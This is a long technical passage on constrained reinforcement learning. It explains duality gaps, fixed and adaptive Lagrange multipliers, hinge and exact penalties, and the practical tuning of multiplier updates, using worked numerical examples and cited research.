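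Ramirez and colleagues state the general rule that a weighted sum can reach only points of the trade-off curve on its convex envelope, the edge of the smallest convex region that contains the curve. In this example the relevant edge is the straight line, and only its ends correspond to values of x. A designer can't easily check in advance whether the curve sags at the limit, because finding its shape there means solving the constrained problem.

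If x could be chosen at random, mixing the two ends could achieve any point on the straight line between them. The counterexample therefore doesn't contradict the theorem for CMDPs, which allows all randomised policies, but it does apply to a reinforcement learning agent that must pick one x deterministically in a single state.

### When a larger model closes the gap

Many learning problems without occupancy measures still have a small duality gap, because the model responds to inputs that vary. In *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021) study supervised problems in which a model minimises one average loss while keeping others under limits. One example is an image classifier that must stay accurate when an attacker slightly alters the images.

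Their argument replaces the coin flip with a division of the inputs. Suppose that, in the example with x, the model first sees a number u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and can choose a different x for each u. It can choose x = π/2 when u is below 0.4 and x = 0 otherwise. The average cost and average return are then both 0.4. This return matches the dual value, so the gap closes without any randomness in the model.

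For this to work with non-convex losses, no single input may have positive probability, because the model cannot split one input between two answers. The underlying space of functions must also be decomposable, meaning it contains every function made by using one member on some inputs and another on the rest. Chamon and colleagues prove a zero gap for classification under these conditions if some function meets the limits strictly. They treat continuous outputs with an additional continuity assumption. If the losses are convex in the model's output, they do not need decomposability or the condition on single inputs.

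A finite network only approximates the functions in that space. Let ν be the largest average error the network needs to make in approximating any of them, and let M bound how fast the losses change with the model's output. The duality gap is then at most

(1 + μ)Mν,

where μ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for slightly tightened limits. In the example with x and u, M is 1 and μ is 1, so a network with ν = 0.01 has a gap of at most 0.02. There is no factor of 1/(1 − γ), because a prediction doesn't affect the next input and errors cannot build up over time.

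A small gap means that the dual value is close to the best achievable loss, but the trained model may still violate a constraint. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, also bound this violation. They assume that all losses are convex in the model's output and that the main loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Under these and some further regularity conditions, any model that minimises the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier has constraint values close to those of the best unrestricted function. The bound on the difference is proportional to √ν, so halving the bound requires reducing ν by a factor of four.

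The experiment used a dataset of criminal defendants and a small network that predicted who would reoffend. The constraints limited how much a prediction could change when the researchers altered the defendant's recorded gender or race. To vary the model's capacity, they compressed the input data by different amounts. The largest constraint violation fell by up to a factor of ten as capacity increased. This supports the theorem, though only on one small classification task.

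The strong convexity assumption fails for CMDPs because return is linear in the occupancy measure. With finitely many states and actions, if the dual function has a minimum at a positive λ, that minimum is a kink, as in the two-action example, unless some deterministic policy has a cost of exactly d. A larger network more accurately represents the policies that tie at the kink, but it doesn't help select among them during training.

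Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, find the same obstacle in supervised learning. They note that a zero gap requires a very large class of functions, while learning from limited data requires a small one. Earlier bounds used one fixed class for both purposes, so they included an error that no amount of data removes. Rahimi and colleagues instead let the class grow with the amount of data, using kernel methods rather than neural networks, and prove that the error in the optimal value disappears. The constraint violation also disappears if the dual function has no kink at its minimum and the trained models satisfy a further convergence condition. Otherwise, a violation may remain, and its size depends on the problem.

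Capacity also has no direct effect on the optimisation error. Just as Paternain and colleagues add δ to their bound, Chamon and colleagues add ρ to theirs when training finds a model whose Lagrangian value is within ρ of the best. They cite evidence that gradient descent finds good solutions for large networks, so ρ may be small in practice, but the duality argument doesn't guarantee this. Their bound also includes a sampling error, which can grow with network size unless the designer collects more data.

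### Adding a quadratic term

Designers can also close the gap by changing the Lagrangian instead of enlarging the model. The augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty with a coefficient α > 0:

J_R − λ(J_C − d) − α(J_C − d)².

This formula applies until the unused allowance, d − J_C, reaches λ/(2α). Beyond that point, the credit for unused allowance stays at λ²/(4α).

In the example with x, take λ = 0.44 and α = 2. The ordinary Lagrangian is about 0.74 at x = π/2, 0.17 at x = 0 and 0.08 at the constrained optimum. The quadratic term lowers the value at x = π/2 to about 0.02, and the cap lowers the value at x = 0 to about 0.02 as well. The value at the constrained optimum stays at 0.08 because the cost there equals the limit, so this point is now the maximiser. On the chart, a downward-opening parabola replaces the straight line and can touch the curve where it sags.

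The 2025 survey *The Augmented Lagrangian Methods* describes strong duality results of this kind for non-convex and even discrete problems, where the ordinary Lagrangian fails. In *AL-CoLe*, Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025) prove one for constrained learning with a fixed network, which does not have to be large. They require continuous losses and a condition that keeps the set of nearly feasible, nearly optimal weights bounded. To show that a finite optimal pair of λ and α exists, they also need conditions on the slopes and curvature of the losses at the optimum. But their convergence theorem assumes that training approaches the global optimum of the augmented Lagrangian, so local maxima are still a problem.

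The limited experimental evidence favours the augmented method. On the same criminal justice dataset, Boero and colleagues found that its final model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary method's and satisfied the constraints better. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) reports that the augmented method also outperformed the ordinary one in fine-tuning language models.

Closing the gap in this way lowers the dual value to the best feasible return without raising that return. In the two-action example with deterministic policies, λ = 0 and α = 3 are enough to close the gap. Always going fast scores 1 − 3 × 0.6² = −0.08, always going slow scores 0, and the dual value falls from 0.4 to 0. The method correctly selects the slow policy, but a return of 0.4 still requires a randomised policy.

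## What goes wrong when the multiplier is fixed

A designer who fixes λ before training gets a policy that maximises the Lagrangian at that value. In the two-action example, the best policy within the limit goes fast with probability p = 0.4, but no fixed λ makes it the only maximiser. When λ is below 1, the maximiser is p = 1, which exceeds the limit, and when λ is above 1, it is p = 0, which is safe but earns no reward. At λ = 1, the Lagrangian is 0.4 for every p, so every policy maximises it.

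### Why the designer cannot guess λ*

Getting close to λ* doesn't help in this example. A weight of 0.99 makes the agent always go fast, and a weight of 1.01 makes it always go slow. The designer would have to know λ* exactly, but it depends on several things that are unknown or likely to change.

The right multiplier, λ*, also depends on how the environment behaves. Suppose going fast causes harm only when the floor is wet, which happens with probability q. If the agent goes fast with probability p, the cost is qp, and λ* is 1/q as long as q is above 0.4. A floor that is wet half the time gives λ* = 2, and one that is wet 80% of the time gives λ* = 1.25. If the floor is wet less than 40% of the time, always going fast meets the limit and λ* is 0. The designer may not know q before the agent starts collecting data. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that in CMDPs generally, the useful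 weights depend on the transition probabilities, which a learning agent doesn't know.

λ* also depends on the limit. Add a medium action with reward 0.8 and cost 0.5 to the original example. At a limit of 0.4, the best policy mixes slow and medium, and each extra unit of allowed cost is worth 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 units of return. At a limit of 0.6, the best policy mixes medium and fast, and an extra unit of cost is worth only 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Relaxing the limit from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore cuts λ* to a quarter of its value.

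Finally, λ* depends on the units of reward and cost. If the designer multiplies every reward by 10, the Lagrangian becomes 10p − λ(p − 0.4), and λ* rises from 1 to 10. The best policy is still p = 0.4, but a weight of 2, which used to make the agent always go slow, now makes it always go fast. Multiplying the cost and its limit by 10 instead divides λ* by 10.

For these reasons a weight that works on one task often fails on another. Ramirez and colleagues add that the problem gets worse with several constraints, because the designer has to choose all the weights jointly. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selects a fixed multiplier separately for each environment, from candidates between 0.3 and 1000.

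### Why the right weight can leave the policy undetermined

Even a designer who knew λ* could end up with a bad policy by training an ordinary agent on the single reward r − λ*c. Csaba Szepesvári, in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, describes as "seriously flawed" the argument that this training should be enough because the best feasible policy maximises the Lagrangian at λ*. A problem with a single reward always has a deterministic maximiser, and a training algorithm may well return that one. That policy solves the weighted problem, but it is the wrong answer to the constrained problem if every deterministic policy is suboptimal under the constraint.

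Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even on average whatever she does, so always playing rock is as good a reply as any other. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win every round. Only playing each move a third of the time herself protects her when Bob can respond.

In the two-action example, the opponent, who picks λ to minimise the Lagrangian, plays Bob's part. If the agent chooses p = 1, the Lagrangian is 1 − 0.6λ, and the opponent can lower it without limit by raising λ. If the agent chooses p = 0, the Lagrangian is 0.4λ, and the opponent can reduce it to 0 by setting λ to 0. At p = 0.4 the Lagrangian is 0.4 for every λ, so the opponent can't gain by changing λ. Fixing λ at 1 stops the opponent from responding, and only that response distinguished p = 0.4 from the other policies.

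### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that the same thing happens in a simple patrol task. An agent moves between a base, R0, and two regions, R1 and R2. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. The objective is to maximize time at the base while spending at least a third of the time in each region. Each requirement can be written as a cost of 1 for every step outside the region, with a limit of 2/3 on the long-run average.

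Let v0, v1 and v2 be the long-run shares of time in the three places. Since v1 and v2 must each be at least 1/3, v0 can be at most 1/3. The agent reaches this limit by tossing a fair coin in every place to choose between the two available moves. No deterministic policy that depends only on the current place can meet both requirements, because it always leaves the base in the same direction and so visits at most one region in the long run.

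With weights λ1 and λ2 on the two requirements, the Lagrangian is

v0 + λ1(v1 − 1/3) + λ2(v2 − 1/3).

An agent trained on this objective earns 1 for each step at the base, λ1 for each step in R1 and λ2 for each step in R2. The table covers all cases where λ1 is at least as large as λ2, and swapping the two regions gives the rest.

| Weights | What maximises the Lagrangian | Result |
|---|---|---|
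| λ2 < λ1 < 1 | Alternate between R0 and R1 | Half the time at the base, never in R2 |
| λ1 = λ2 < 1 | Leave either region at once | Half the time at the base, so at least one region gets less than a third |
| λ2 < λ1 = 1 | Any division of time between R0 and R1 | Never in R2 |
| λ1 = λ2 = 1 | Every policy | Anything |
| λ1 > 1, λ2 < λ1 | Stay in R1 for good | Never in R2 or at the base |
| λ1 = λ2 > 1 | Enter a region and stay for good | Never at the base, and only one region visited in any run |

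In the last case, an agent that picks its region with a fair coin meets both limits on average over many runs, but its return is 0, and 1/3 was possible. The optimal policy maximises the Lagrangian only when both weights are exactly 1, and at those weights every other policy maximises it too. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues call it a tautology that the optimal policy is among these maximisers, and say this doesn't help anyone find it.

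### Why the values agree when the policies do not

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show (Proposition 1) that every optimal policy of the constrained problem also maximises the Lagrangian at λ*. This follows from the inequalities used to derive complementary slackness. When the duality gap is zero, the Lagrangian value of an optimal policy at λ* equals g(λ*), its maximum over all policies.

Proposition 1 also explains why ties are unavoidable when no deterministic policy is optimal under the constraint. The weighted problem has a single reward, so it has a deterministic maximiser. By the proposition, the randomised optimum of the constrained problem is a maximiser too. These are two different policies with the same Lagrangian value. Any mixture of their occupancy measures also has that value, so there are infinitely many maximisers.

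This is consistent with the zero duality gap, which concerns only the Lagrangian's maximum value. In the two-action example that value is 0.4, the same as the best feasible return, but policies with different returns reach it. Always going fast returns 1, minus a penalty of 0.6 for exceeding the limit, while always going slow returns 0, plus a credit of 0.4 for the unused allowance. Only p = 0.4 has a return of 0.4 with neither penalty nor credit.

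Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be widespread because constrained problems often have randomised solutions. They propose to keep changing the multipliers while the agent runs. Some ties matter much more than others, though. By the linear programming argument, a single cost limit requires randomisation in at most one state. In a large problem, the two deterministic policies that tie there may have nearly the same cost. A weight slightly above λ* then selects the lower-cost policy, and the lost return is λ* times the unused allowance. For a robot with λ* = 0.2 and a limit of 25 unsafe steps, a policy that takes 24 lowers the return by only 0.2. The two examples are extreme because they have so few deterministic policies.

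### Why one weight may not suit the whole of training

λ* describes the trade-off at the best feasible policy. An agent early in training is usually far from that policy, and the same weight can push it in an unhelpful direction.

Suppose the robot's best policy returns 18 with 25 unsafe steps. At λ = 0.2, it scores 18 − 0.2 × 25 = 13. At the start of training, the robot wanders, drives through hazards on 50 steps and reaches the goal area once by chance, for a return of 1. That scores 1 − 0.2 × 50 = −9, while parking scores 0. The quickest way to improve is to move less, so the robot may learn to park before it learns to reach the goal. With λ = 0 at this stage, wandering would score 1, so parking would not improve the score.

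Starting with a low weight makes the robot drive through more hazards while it learns. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) argues that a safe agent must avoid hazards throughout training as well as at the end. This matters much more for a physical robot than for a simulated one. An adaptive multiplier alone doesn't solve the problem, because policies often break the limit in the middle of training under ordinary adaptive updates too, as the same paper notes.

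The strength of the push should also depend on how quickly the cost responds to changes in the network. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) calculates the smallest change to the network's weights that would bring a policy back to the limit. To a first approximation, the size of this change is the excess cost divided by the cost's steepness (the length of its gradient). If the cost is 10 over the limit, the change has size 5 when the steepness is 2 and size 20 when it is 0.5. With a fixed λ, the push from the penalty is λ times the steepness, so it is a quarter as strong in the second case, even though the required change is four times larger.

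Adaptive multipliers change during training, though not always in the same direction. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), the agent at first followed the demand for power and broke the temperature limits, and the multipliers grew during training. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* studies agents that improve from one episode to the next by conditioning on their own history. Their average multiplier peaked within the first three episodes on navigation and velocity tasks, and around the tenth on the DarkRoom task, then slowly declined. These changes are only indirect evidence that a changing weight is better than a fixed one. A multiplier that responds to excess cost will rise while the agent is over the limit, whether or not a well-chosen constant would have produced a better final policy.

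### When a fixed weight works well

A fixed weight is reasonable when the best policy is the only maximiser at λ*. Suppose the agent chooses a speed a between 0 and 1, with reward √a, cost a and a limit of 0.4. For λ of at least 1/2, the only maximiser of √a − λa is a = 1/(4λ²). This equals 0.4 at λ* ≈ 0.79, so a designer who knew λ* would get the right policy. An error in λ is also less serious than in the two-action example, since λ = 0.75 gives a speed of 0.44 instead of full speed. Ramirez and colleagues otherwise argue against fixed penalties, but accept them in principle for convex problems like this one, provided the designer knows the right coefficient.

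The weight doesn't need to be precise if a deterministic policy uses exactly the allowed cost. With the medium action from earlier and a limit of 0.5, the best policy always chooses medium, and this policy maximizes the penalized objective for every λ between 0.4 and 1.6.

Finding a suitable weight by trial and error can also be affordable. If each weighted problem has a unique maximiser and training finds it, the cost of the resulting policy never rises as λ rises. To see why, take a lower weight λ_1 with maximiser π_1 and a higher weight λ_2 with maximiser π_2. Each policy scores at least as well as the other at its own weight. Adding the two inequalities gives

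(λ_2 − λ_1)(J_C(π_1) − J_C(π_2)) ≥ 0,

so π_1 costs at least as much as π_2. The designer can therefore search by repeatedly halving an interval, or train with many weights at once and see a range of trade-offs before settling on a limit. This is attractive when a training run takes minutes. When it takes weeks, adapting the multiplier within one run is likely to be cheaper: Ramirez and colleagues measured an overhead of about 5% per run in one supervised task and under 2% in another.

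A fixed weight also keeps the objective stationary. The reward for an action in a given state stays the same throughout training, so the designer can use standard algorithms and doesn't have to tune an update rule for the multiplier. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) reports an experiment that supports this. An agent had to spread its time as evenly as possible over a gridworld while respecting a safety limit. One version used a fixed penalty on the square of the excess cost, and the other used a tuned method that alternated between improving the policy and updating a multiplier. Over the last 1,000 rounds of training, the first version was within 0.01 of meeting the limit at 92% of checkpoints, against 51% for the second, whose cost kept swinging around the limit. The experiment tested only one adaptive method, and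 its fixed penalty differs from an ordinary weight on cost because it is zero when the policy is within the limit.

### Penalising only the excess

Penalties that vanish within the limit deserve separate treatment, because they avoid the failures at λ* described above. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt them from their criticism. The simplest is the hinge, which charges λ for each unit of cost over the limit and gives no credit for staying under it:

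J_R(π) − λ max(0, J_C(π) − d).

In the two-action example, the objective is p − λ max(0, p − 0.4). Up to p = 0.4, the penalty is zero and the objective rises with p. Beyond that point, the slope is 1 − λ, which is negative for every λ above 1, so the maximum is at p = 0.4 whether λ is 1.1, 2 or 50. The designer no longer has to set λ to exactly λ*, and the best policy no longer gets the same score as worse ones.

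Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, give a short proof for convex problems, and the argument needs only a zero duality gap and an optimal multiplier. Take any λ above λ* and any policy π that exceeds the limit. Its penalty is larger at λ than at λ*, so

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) < J_R(π) − λ*(J_C(π) − d) ≤ g(λ*) = P*.

Every policy over the limit therefore scores less than P*. Policies within the limit score their own return, so the best feasible policies, and only those, maximise the score. A penalty with this property at a finite weight is called exact.

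*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduced exact penalties to safe reinforcement learning. Its theorem allows a weight equal to λ*, but the two-action example shows that the weight must be strictly greater. At λ = 1, the hinge objective is flat from p = 0.4 to p = 1, so always going fast ties with the best policy. The proof derives a contradiction from a chain of inequalities, but these can all be equalities, in which case there is no contradiction.

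The weight λ on the hinge penalty may have to be larger still when there is a duality gap. If the two-action example allows only deterministic policies, always going fast scores 1 − 0.6λ and always going slow scores 0. The slow policy therefore scores higher only when λ is above about 1.67, although λ* is 1. In the earlier example with return 1 − cos x and cost sin x, no weight on the ordinary penalty recovers the constrained optimum, but the hinge penalty recovers it for any λ above about 1.53.

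The designer still needs to know roughly how large λ* could be, and the earlier bound from a known safe policy can provide this. In *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026), where all returns lie between 0 and 1, the bound simplifies to 1 divided by that policy's safety margin. For the two-action example, this is 1/0.4 = 2.5, so any weight above 2.5 is sure to be enough. Without such a bound, the designer can adjust the penalty during the run, as in *Exact Penalty Method for Variationally Coherent Stochastic Programming Problems* (2026), but then the weight is no longer fixed.

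### Why the hinge is harder to train

Unlike an ordinary weighted cost, a hinge on the expected cost can't be subtracted from the reward at each step, because whether the penalty applies depends on the policy's average cost over all its steps and episodes. In the two-action example, a per-step reward can only assign one number to going fast and another to going slow, so the expected reward is linear in p and can't have its only maximum at 0.4. Applying the hinge to each decision separately doesn't help, because it subtracts 0.6λ from the reward every time the agent goes fast. The agent then always goes fast if λ is below about 1.67 and never does if λ is above it.

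Training has to use the gradient of the hinge instead. This is the gradient of the return alone when the average cost is under the limit, and the gradient of J_R − λJ_C when it is over. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025), which uses a fixed hinge to train language models, writes this as a switch that turns the cost term on and off. So although the designer fixes λ, the effective weight on the cost jumps between 0 and λ, and the algorithm has to measure the cost to determine which applies. For their squared penalty, Wolf and colleagues also point out that estimating the size of the excess and the gradient of the cost from the same batch of episodes makes the two estimates dependent and biases the result.

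The size of λ matters again when cost measurements are noisy. Suppose the agent estimates its cost from 100 fresh trials before each small update of p. On average, p stops moving when the upward push of 1 equals λ times the probability that the estimate exceeds 0.4. At λ = 2, half the estimates must exceed the limit for the two to balance, so p stays close to 0.4. At λ = 10, the balance requires only a tenth of the estimates to exceed it, and p settles near 0.34. At λ = 100, p settles near 0.3. Setting λ too high therefore makes the policy more cautious than the limit requires, even though the exact objective has the same maximiser in all three cases.

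The updates also become very uneven. With a step size of 0.01 and λ = 100, each update under the limit raises p by 0.01, but a single update over the limit lowers it by 0.99, which sends p to 0. The agent then needs 40 updates to recover. A much smaller step size would prevent the collapse but slow learning about reward by the same factor.

Squaring the excess makes the penalty smooth at the limit, but then no finite weight enforces the limit exactly. For any λ above 5/6, the maximiser of p − λ max(0, p − 0.4)² is p = 0.4 + 1/(2λ), which is always over the limit of 0.4. It is 0.45 at λ = 10 and 0.405 at λ = 100. A larger weight reduces the violation but slows training. In Wolf and colleagues' gridworld, raising the weight from 0.005 to 100 increased the time to convergence from about 2,200 rounds to about 10,000. Once the weight was large enough to enforce the limit, further increases barely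 changed the final policy's performance.

Zhang and colleagues face the same trade-off with their hinge. The weight must exceed an unknown multiplier, but each update relies on data from the previous policy, and the worst-case error from using this older data grows in proportion to the weight. In practice, they address this by rescaling the estimated advantages, which measure how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average. The rescaled advantages have roughly the same spread on every task, which removes much of the dependence on units. They report good results with one fixed weight across several tasks and stable training over a wide range of weights.

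An exact penalty guarantees the right maximiser, but training can still get stuck at a poor policy before reaching it. Milosevic and colleagues argue, with a diagram rather than a proof, that neural network policies are more likely to get stuck at a local maximum if they reach the limit too early. Their method keeps each update some distance inside the limit and lets the policy approach it gradually. They also raise or lower the penalty weight linearly during training, although their theory allows a constant weight.

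## The basic update, raising the multiplier when cost exceeds the limit

The hinge penalty keeps λ fixed and uses the measured cost only to decide whether the penalty applies. An adaptive multiplier uses the same measurement to change λ itself. After each round of training, the rule is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η > 0 is the step size. If the limit is 25 unsafe steps and the robot averages 35, a step size of 0.01 raises λ by 0.1. If the robot averages 20, λ falls by 0.05. The multiplier stops changing only when the cost equals the limit, or when λ is zero and the cost is below the limit. These are the two cases that complementary slackness allows.

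### Where the rule comes from

The rule solves the dual problem by moving λ downhill on the dual function g, which requires the slope of g. A small change in λ affects g directly, because λ appears in the formula, and indirectly, because a different policy may become the best one. By Danskin's theorem, the indirect effect vanishes for small changes, because the Lagrangian is flat in the policy at its maximum. Economists call this the envelope theorem. *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes* (Borkar, 2005) used it to analyse an early learning algorithm for CMDPs.

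Only the direct effect of λ is left, so if π_λ is the best policy at λ, the slope of g is −(J_C(π_λ) − d). A step of size η against this slope gives λ + η(J_C − d), and taking the maximum of this value and 0 keeps λ from going negative.

At a kink, where several policies tie, g has no single slope. An inequality covers this case too. For any other multiplier λ',

g(λ') ≥ L(π_λ, λ') = g(λ) − (J_C(π_λ) − d)(λ' − λ).

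The right-hand side is a straight line that touches g at λ and never rises above it. The slope of such a line is a subgradient, so the rule is called projected subgradient descent. Any of the tied policies gives a valid subgradient, so the algorithm doesn't need to detect the kink.

A subgradient descent step can raise g. In the two-action example, a step with η = 0.3 moves λ from 0.96 to 1.14 and raises g from 0.424 to 0.456. But λ moves closer to λ* whenever g(λ) is more than η(J_C − d)²/2 above its minimum, so a smaller step size eventually brings λ closer to λ*.

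### The training loop

Finding π_λ exactly would take a complete training run, so practical algorithms improve the policy only a little between updates of λ. They usually include critics, networks that predict the total future reward or cost from a given state. One round goes as follows.

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the reward and cost of every step.
2. Estimate J_C as the average total cost of those episodes.
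3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), using the estimate.
4. Update the reward critic and the cost critic on the new data.
5. Adjust the policy to increase (J_R − λJ_C)/(1 + λ), using the critics to judge which actions were better than average.

The next round starts with the new policy. OmniSafe adds these steps to several standard algorithms, including PPO, a widely used method that limits how far each update can move the policy. In OmniSafe's explanation, λ is updated after the policy, but in its code outline λ is updated first. If λ is updated last, each policy update uses a multiplier based on the previous batch, so the penalty responds one round later.

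Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates to a reasonable size, because the weights on reward and cost, 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), always add up to 1. It doesn't change which policy is best at a given λ. At the same learning rate, raising λ from 1 to 99 would make the cost term's contribution to the update 99 times larger without the division, but only about twice as large with it. The division also makes the weight on reward drop from 1/2 to 1/100, so the agent learns very little about its task until λ comes down again.

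### Six violations and a five-step cycle

Suppose the agent in the two-action example can find the best policy at each λ exactly, and start with λ = 0 and η = 0.3. Going fast costs 1, which is 0.6 over the limit, so each round of going fast raises λ by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The agent goes fast and breaks the limit at the first six values of λ, which are 0, 0.18, 0.36, 0.54, 0.72 and 0.90. The sixth update raises λ to 1.08, where going slow is best. From then on, λ repeats a five-round cycle.

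| λ | Best action | Cost minus limit | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | Slow | −0.4 | 0.96 |
| 0.96 | Fast | 0.6 | 1.14 |
| 1.14 | Slow | −0.4 | 1.02 |
| 1.02 | Slow | −0.4 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | Fast | 0.6 | 1.08 |

The agent goes fast in two rounds out of five, so its average cost and average return over a cycle are both 0.4, the same as for the best feasible policy. But the agent doesn't follow that policy in any single round. If training stops after the second or fifth row, the designer is left with a policy that always exceeds the limit. If it stops after any other row, the policy earns nothing.

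The average cost ends up near the limit because λ adds up the violations. Write e_k for the cost minus the limit in round k. As long as λ never has to be reset to 0, each round adds ηe_k, so after K rounds from λ = 0 the average excess is λ_K/(ηK). Resets can only raise λ above this running total, so in general the average excess is at most λ_K/(ηK). After 100 rounds of the example, λ is 0.90 and the average excess is 0.90/30 = 0.03. The agent has gone fast 43 times, three more than the limit allows. The extra three come from the first six rounds, and their effect on the average fades as training continues.

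The average return has a similar guarantee. Squaring the update rule gives

λ_{k+1}² ≤ λ_k² + 2ηλ_k e_k + η²e_k².

Adding this up over all rounds shows that the average of λ_k e_k is at least −ηB/2, where B is the largest possible value of e_k². If the policy in round k maximises the Lagrangian, its return is at least P* + λ_k e_k, since g(λ_k) is never below P*. The average return is therefore at least P* − ηB/2.

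A smaller η tightens the bound on the return but loosens the bound on violations, which can then last longer. Mondal and Aggarwal (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, find the same trade-off for policies such as neural networks, where the maximisation is only approximate. If the designer knows the number of rounds K in advance, setting η proportional to 1/√K makes both errors shrink in proportion to 1/√K.

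### Starting value and step size

The two-action example shows what the step size does when λ starts at 0.

| η | Rounds over the limit before λ first exceeds 1 | λ afterwards | Average cost over a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 56 | 0.990 to 1.014 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0.90 to 1.14 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 to 2.4 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1 | 0, 6, 2, repeating | 0.33 |

A step size of η = 0.03 keeps λ very close to its optimal value, but only after 56 violations, and the policy still switches between always fast and always slow. At η = 10, λ would fall from 2 to −2, but the rule resets it to 0. The reset discards part of the decrease for staying under the limit, so the agent is more cautious than it needs to be.

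A large step size is more harmful in practice because a neural network policy can't jump to the best reply in one round, so λ can go far past λ* before the policy responds. A high starting value causes a similar problem. With η = 0.3 and λ starting at 3, the agent in the example goes slow for 17 rounds and gets no reward. According to OmniSafe, designers have to compromise, since a large starting value or learning rate may lead to low reward and a small one to violations.

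Published settings for λ vary widely. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) started λ at 0 for six simulated robots and at 0.6 for a simulated Mars rover, to save time early in training. For the robots, the learning rate of λ was 600 times smaller than the policy's. They also made this rate decay to avoid oscillation, but so slowly that it could fall by only about 0.1% over a million steps.

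### An upper bound on λ

Most convergence proofs require a cap, λ_max, on λ. The cap has to be above λ*. With a cap of 0.9 in the two-action example, λ rises to 0.9 and stays there, and the agent goes fast in every round.

The earlier bound from a known safe policy gives a suitable value. When each reward lies between 0 and 1, discounted returns lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so a policy with a cost at least ξ below the limit guarantees that λ* is at most 1/((1 − γ)ξ). Mondal and Aggarwal use twice this amount, as does *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*:

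λ_max = 2/((1 − γ)ξ).

The factor of two comes from the last step of the proof. The analysis first shows that

(average shortfall in return) + λ_max × (average violation) ≤ ε

for some small error ε. The shortfall can be negative, because policies over the limit may return more than P*. By the price inequality, though, they can gain at most λ* for each unit of violation. The average violation is therefore at most ε/(λ_max − λ*). This says nothing if the cap equals λ*, but with the doubled cap the denominator is at least half of λ_max. In the two-action example, γ = 0 and ξ = 0.4, so the cap is 5.

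The cap is very high when the safe policy meets the limit by only a narrow margin. For γ = 0.99 and ξ = 0.1, it is 2,000, which does little to prevent overshoot. If λ stays at a high cap during training, the policy may be stuck, or there may be no policy that meets the limit.

### Which cost drives the update

The cost in the update must be measured in the same way as the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000 steps, but the designer takes J_C from a critic with discount factor 0.99. If the unsafe steps are spread evenly, an agent with 250 of them has a discounted cost of about 25, so the multiplier does not rise even though the agent is at ten times the intended limit. Discounting also makes timing matter, since a collision at step 500 counts for less than 1% of a collision at the start.

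Tessler and colleagues avoid this problem by using two costs. They train the critic and the policy on the discounted cost, which is easier to learn, but update λ using the original constraint, measured over whole episodes. This lets them limit quantities that are not discounted totals, such as the average torque in a robot's joints or the rover's probability of crashing.

When the limit applies to a discounted total, computing that total exactly would require infinitely long episodes. Mondal and Aggarwal instead stop each simulated run with probability 1 − γ at each step and add up the costs without discounting. The run reaches step t with probability γ^t, so the expected sum equals the discounted total.

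### Noisy and outdated measurements

Random errors in the measured cost do less harm here than with the hinge penalty, because the update is linear in the cost. Errors that average zero largely cancel over many rounds, provided λ stays away from 0 and the cap. Near 0 they don't cancel, because λ can rise but can't go below 0. A policy slightly under the limit may then receive a small, unnecessary penalty.

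A running average of the cost reduces the noise. The algorithm in *Finite Time Analysis of Constrained Actor Critic and Constrained Natural Actor Critic* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2023) updates such an average after every step and compares it with the limit. But the average includes the costs of older policies, so λ responds late.

Delay in measuring the cost can be worse than noise. Suppose each update in the two-action example, with η = 0.3, uses the cost from five rounds earlier, and the agent was already going fast before training began. λ now climbs to 1.98 and then falls to 0.30. The agent goes slow for 14 rounds and then fast for nine.

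Algorithms that reuse old data are especially prone to this. In preliminary experiments for *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the researchers updated λ very often from a large store of past steps, many from earlier policies. The multipliers overshot considerably and did not settle well. Freezing the policy while collecting a fresh batch would solve the problem, but the agent would learn nothing in the meantime. Designers can also damp the swings by adding terms that respond to the current excess and its rate of change.

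### One critic or several

A designer can train a single critic to predict the future total of r − λc, or separate critics for reward and cost. The single critic needs only one network, but its target changes whenever λ changes. Take a state with an expected future reward of 10 and an expected future cost of 5. The single critic should predict 5 at λ = 1 and 2.5 at λ = 1.5, although the environment and the policy are the same. Separate critics still predict 10 and 5, and the algorithm combines them at the new λ without retraining.

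The faster λ changes, the larger the error. If λ rises by 0.01 per update, the target in this example falls by 0.05 each time, and a critic that corrects a tenth of its error per update will lag behind by about 0.5. While λ is rising, the mixed critic consistently overestimates the value of costly states, just when the agent most needs to avoid them.

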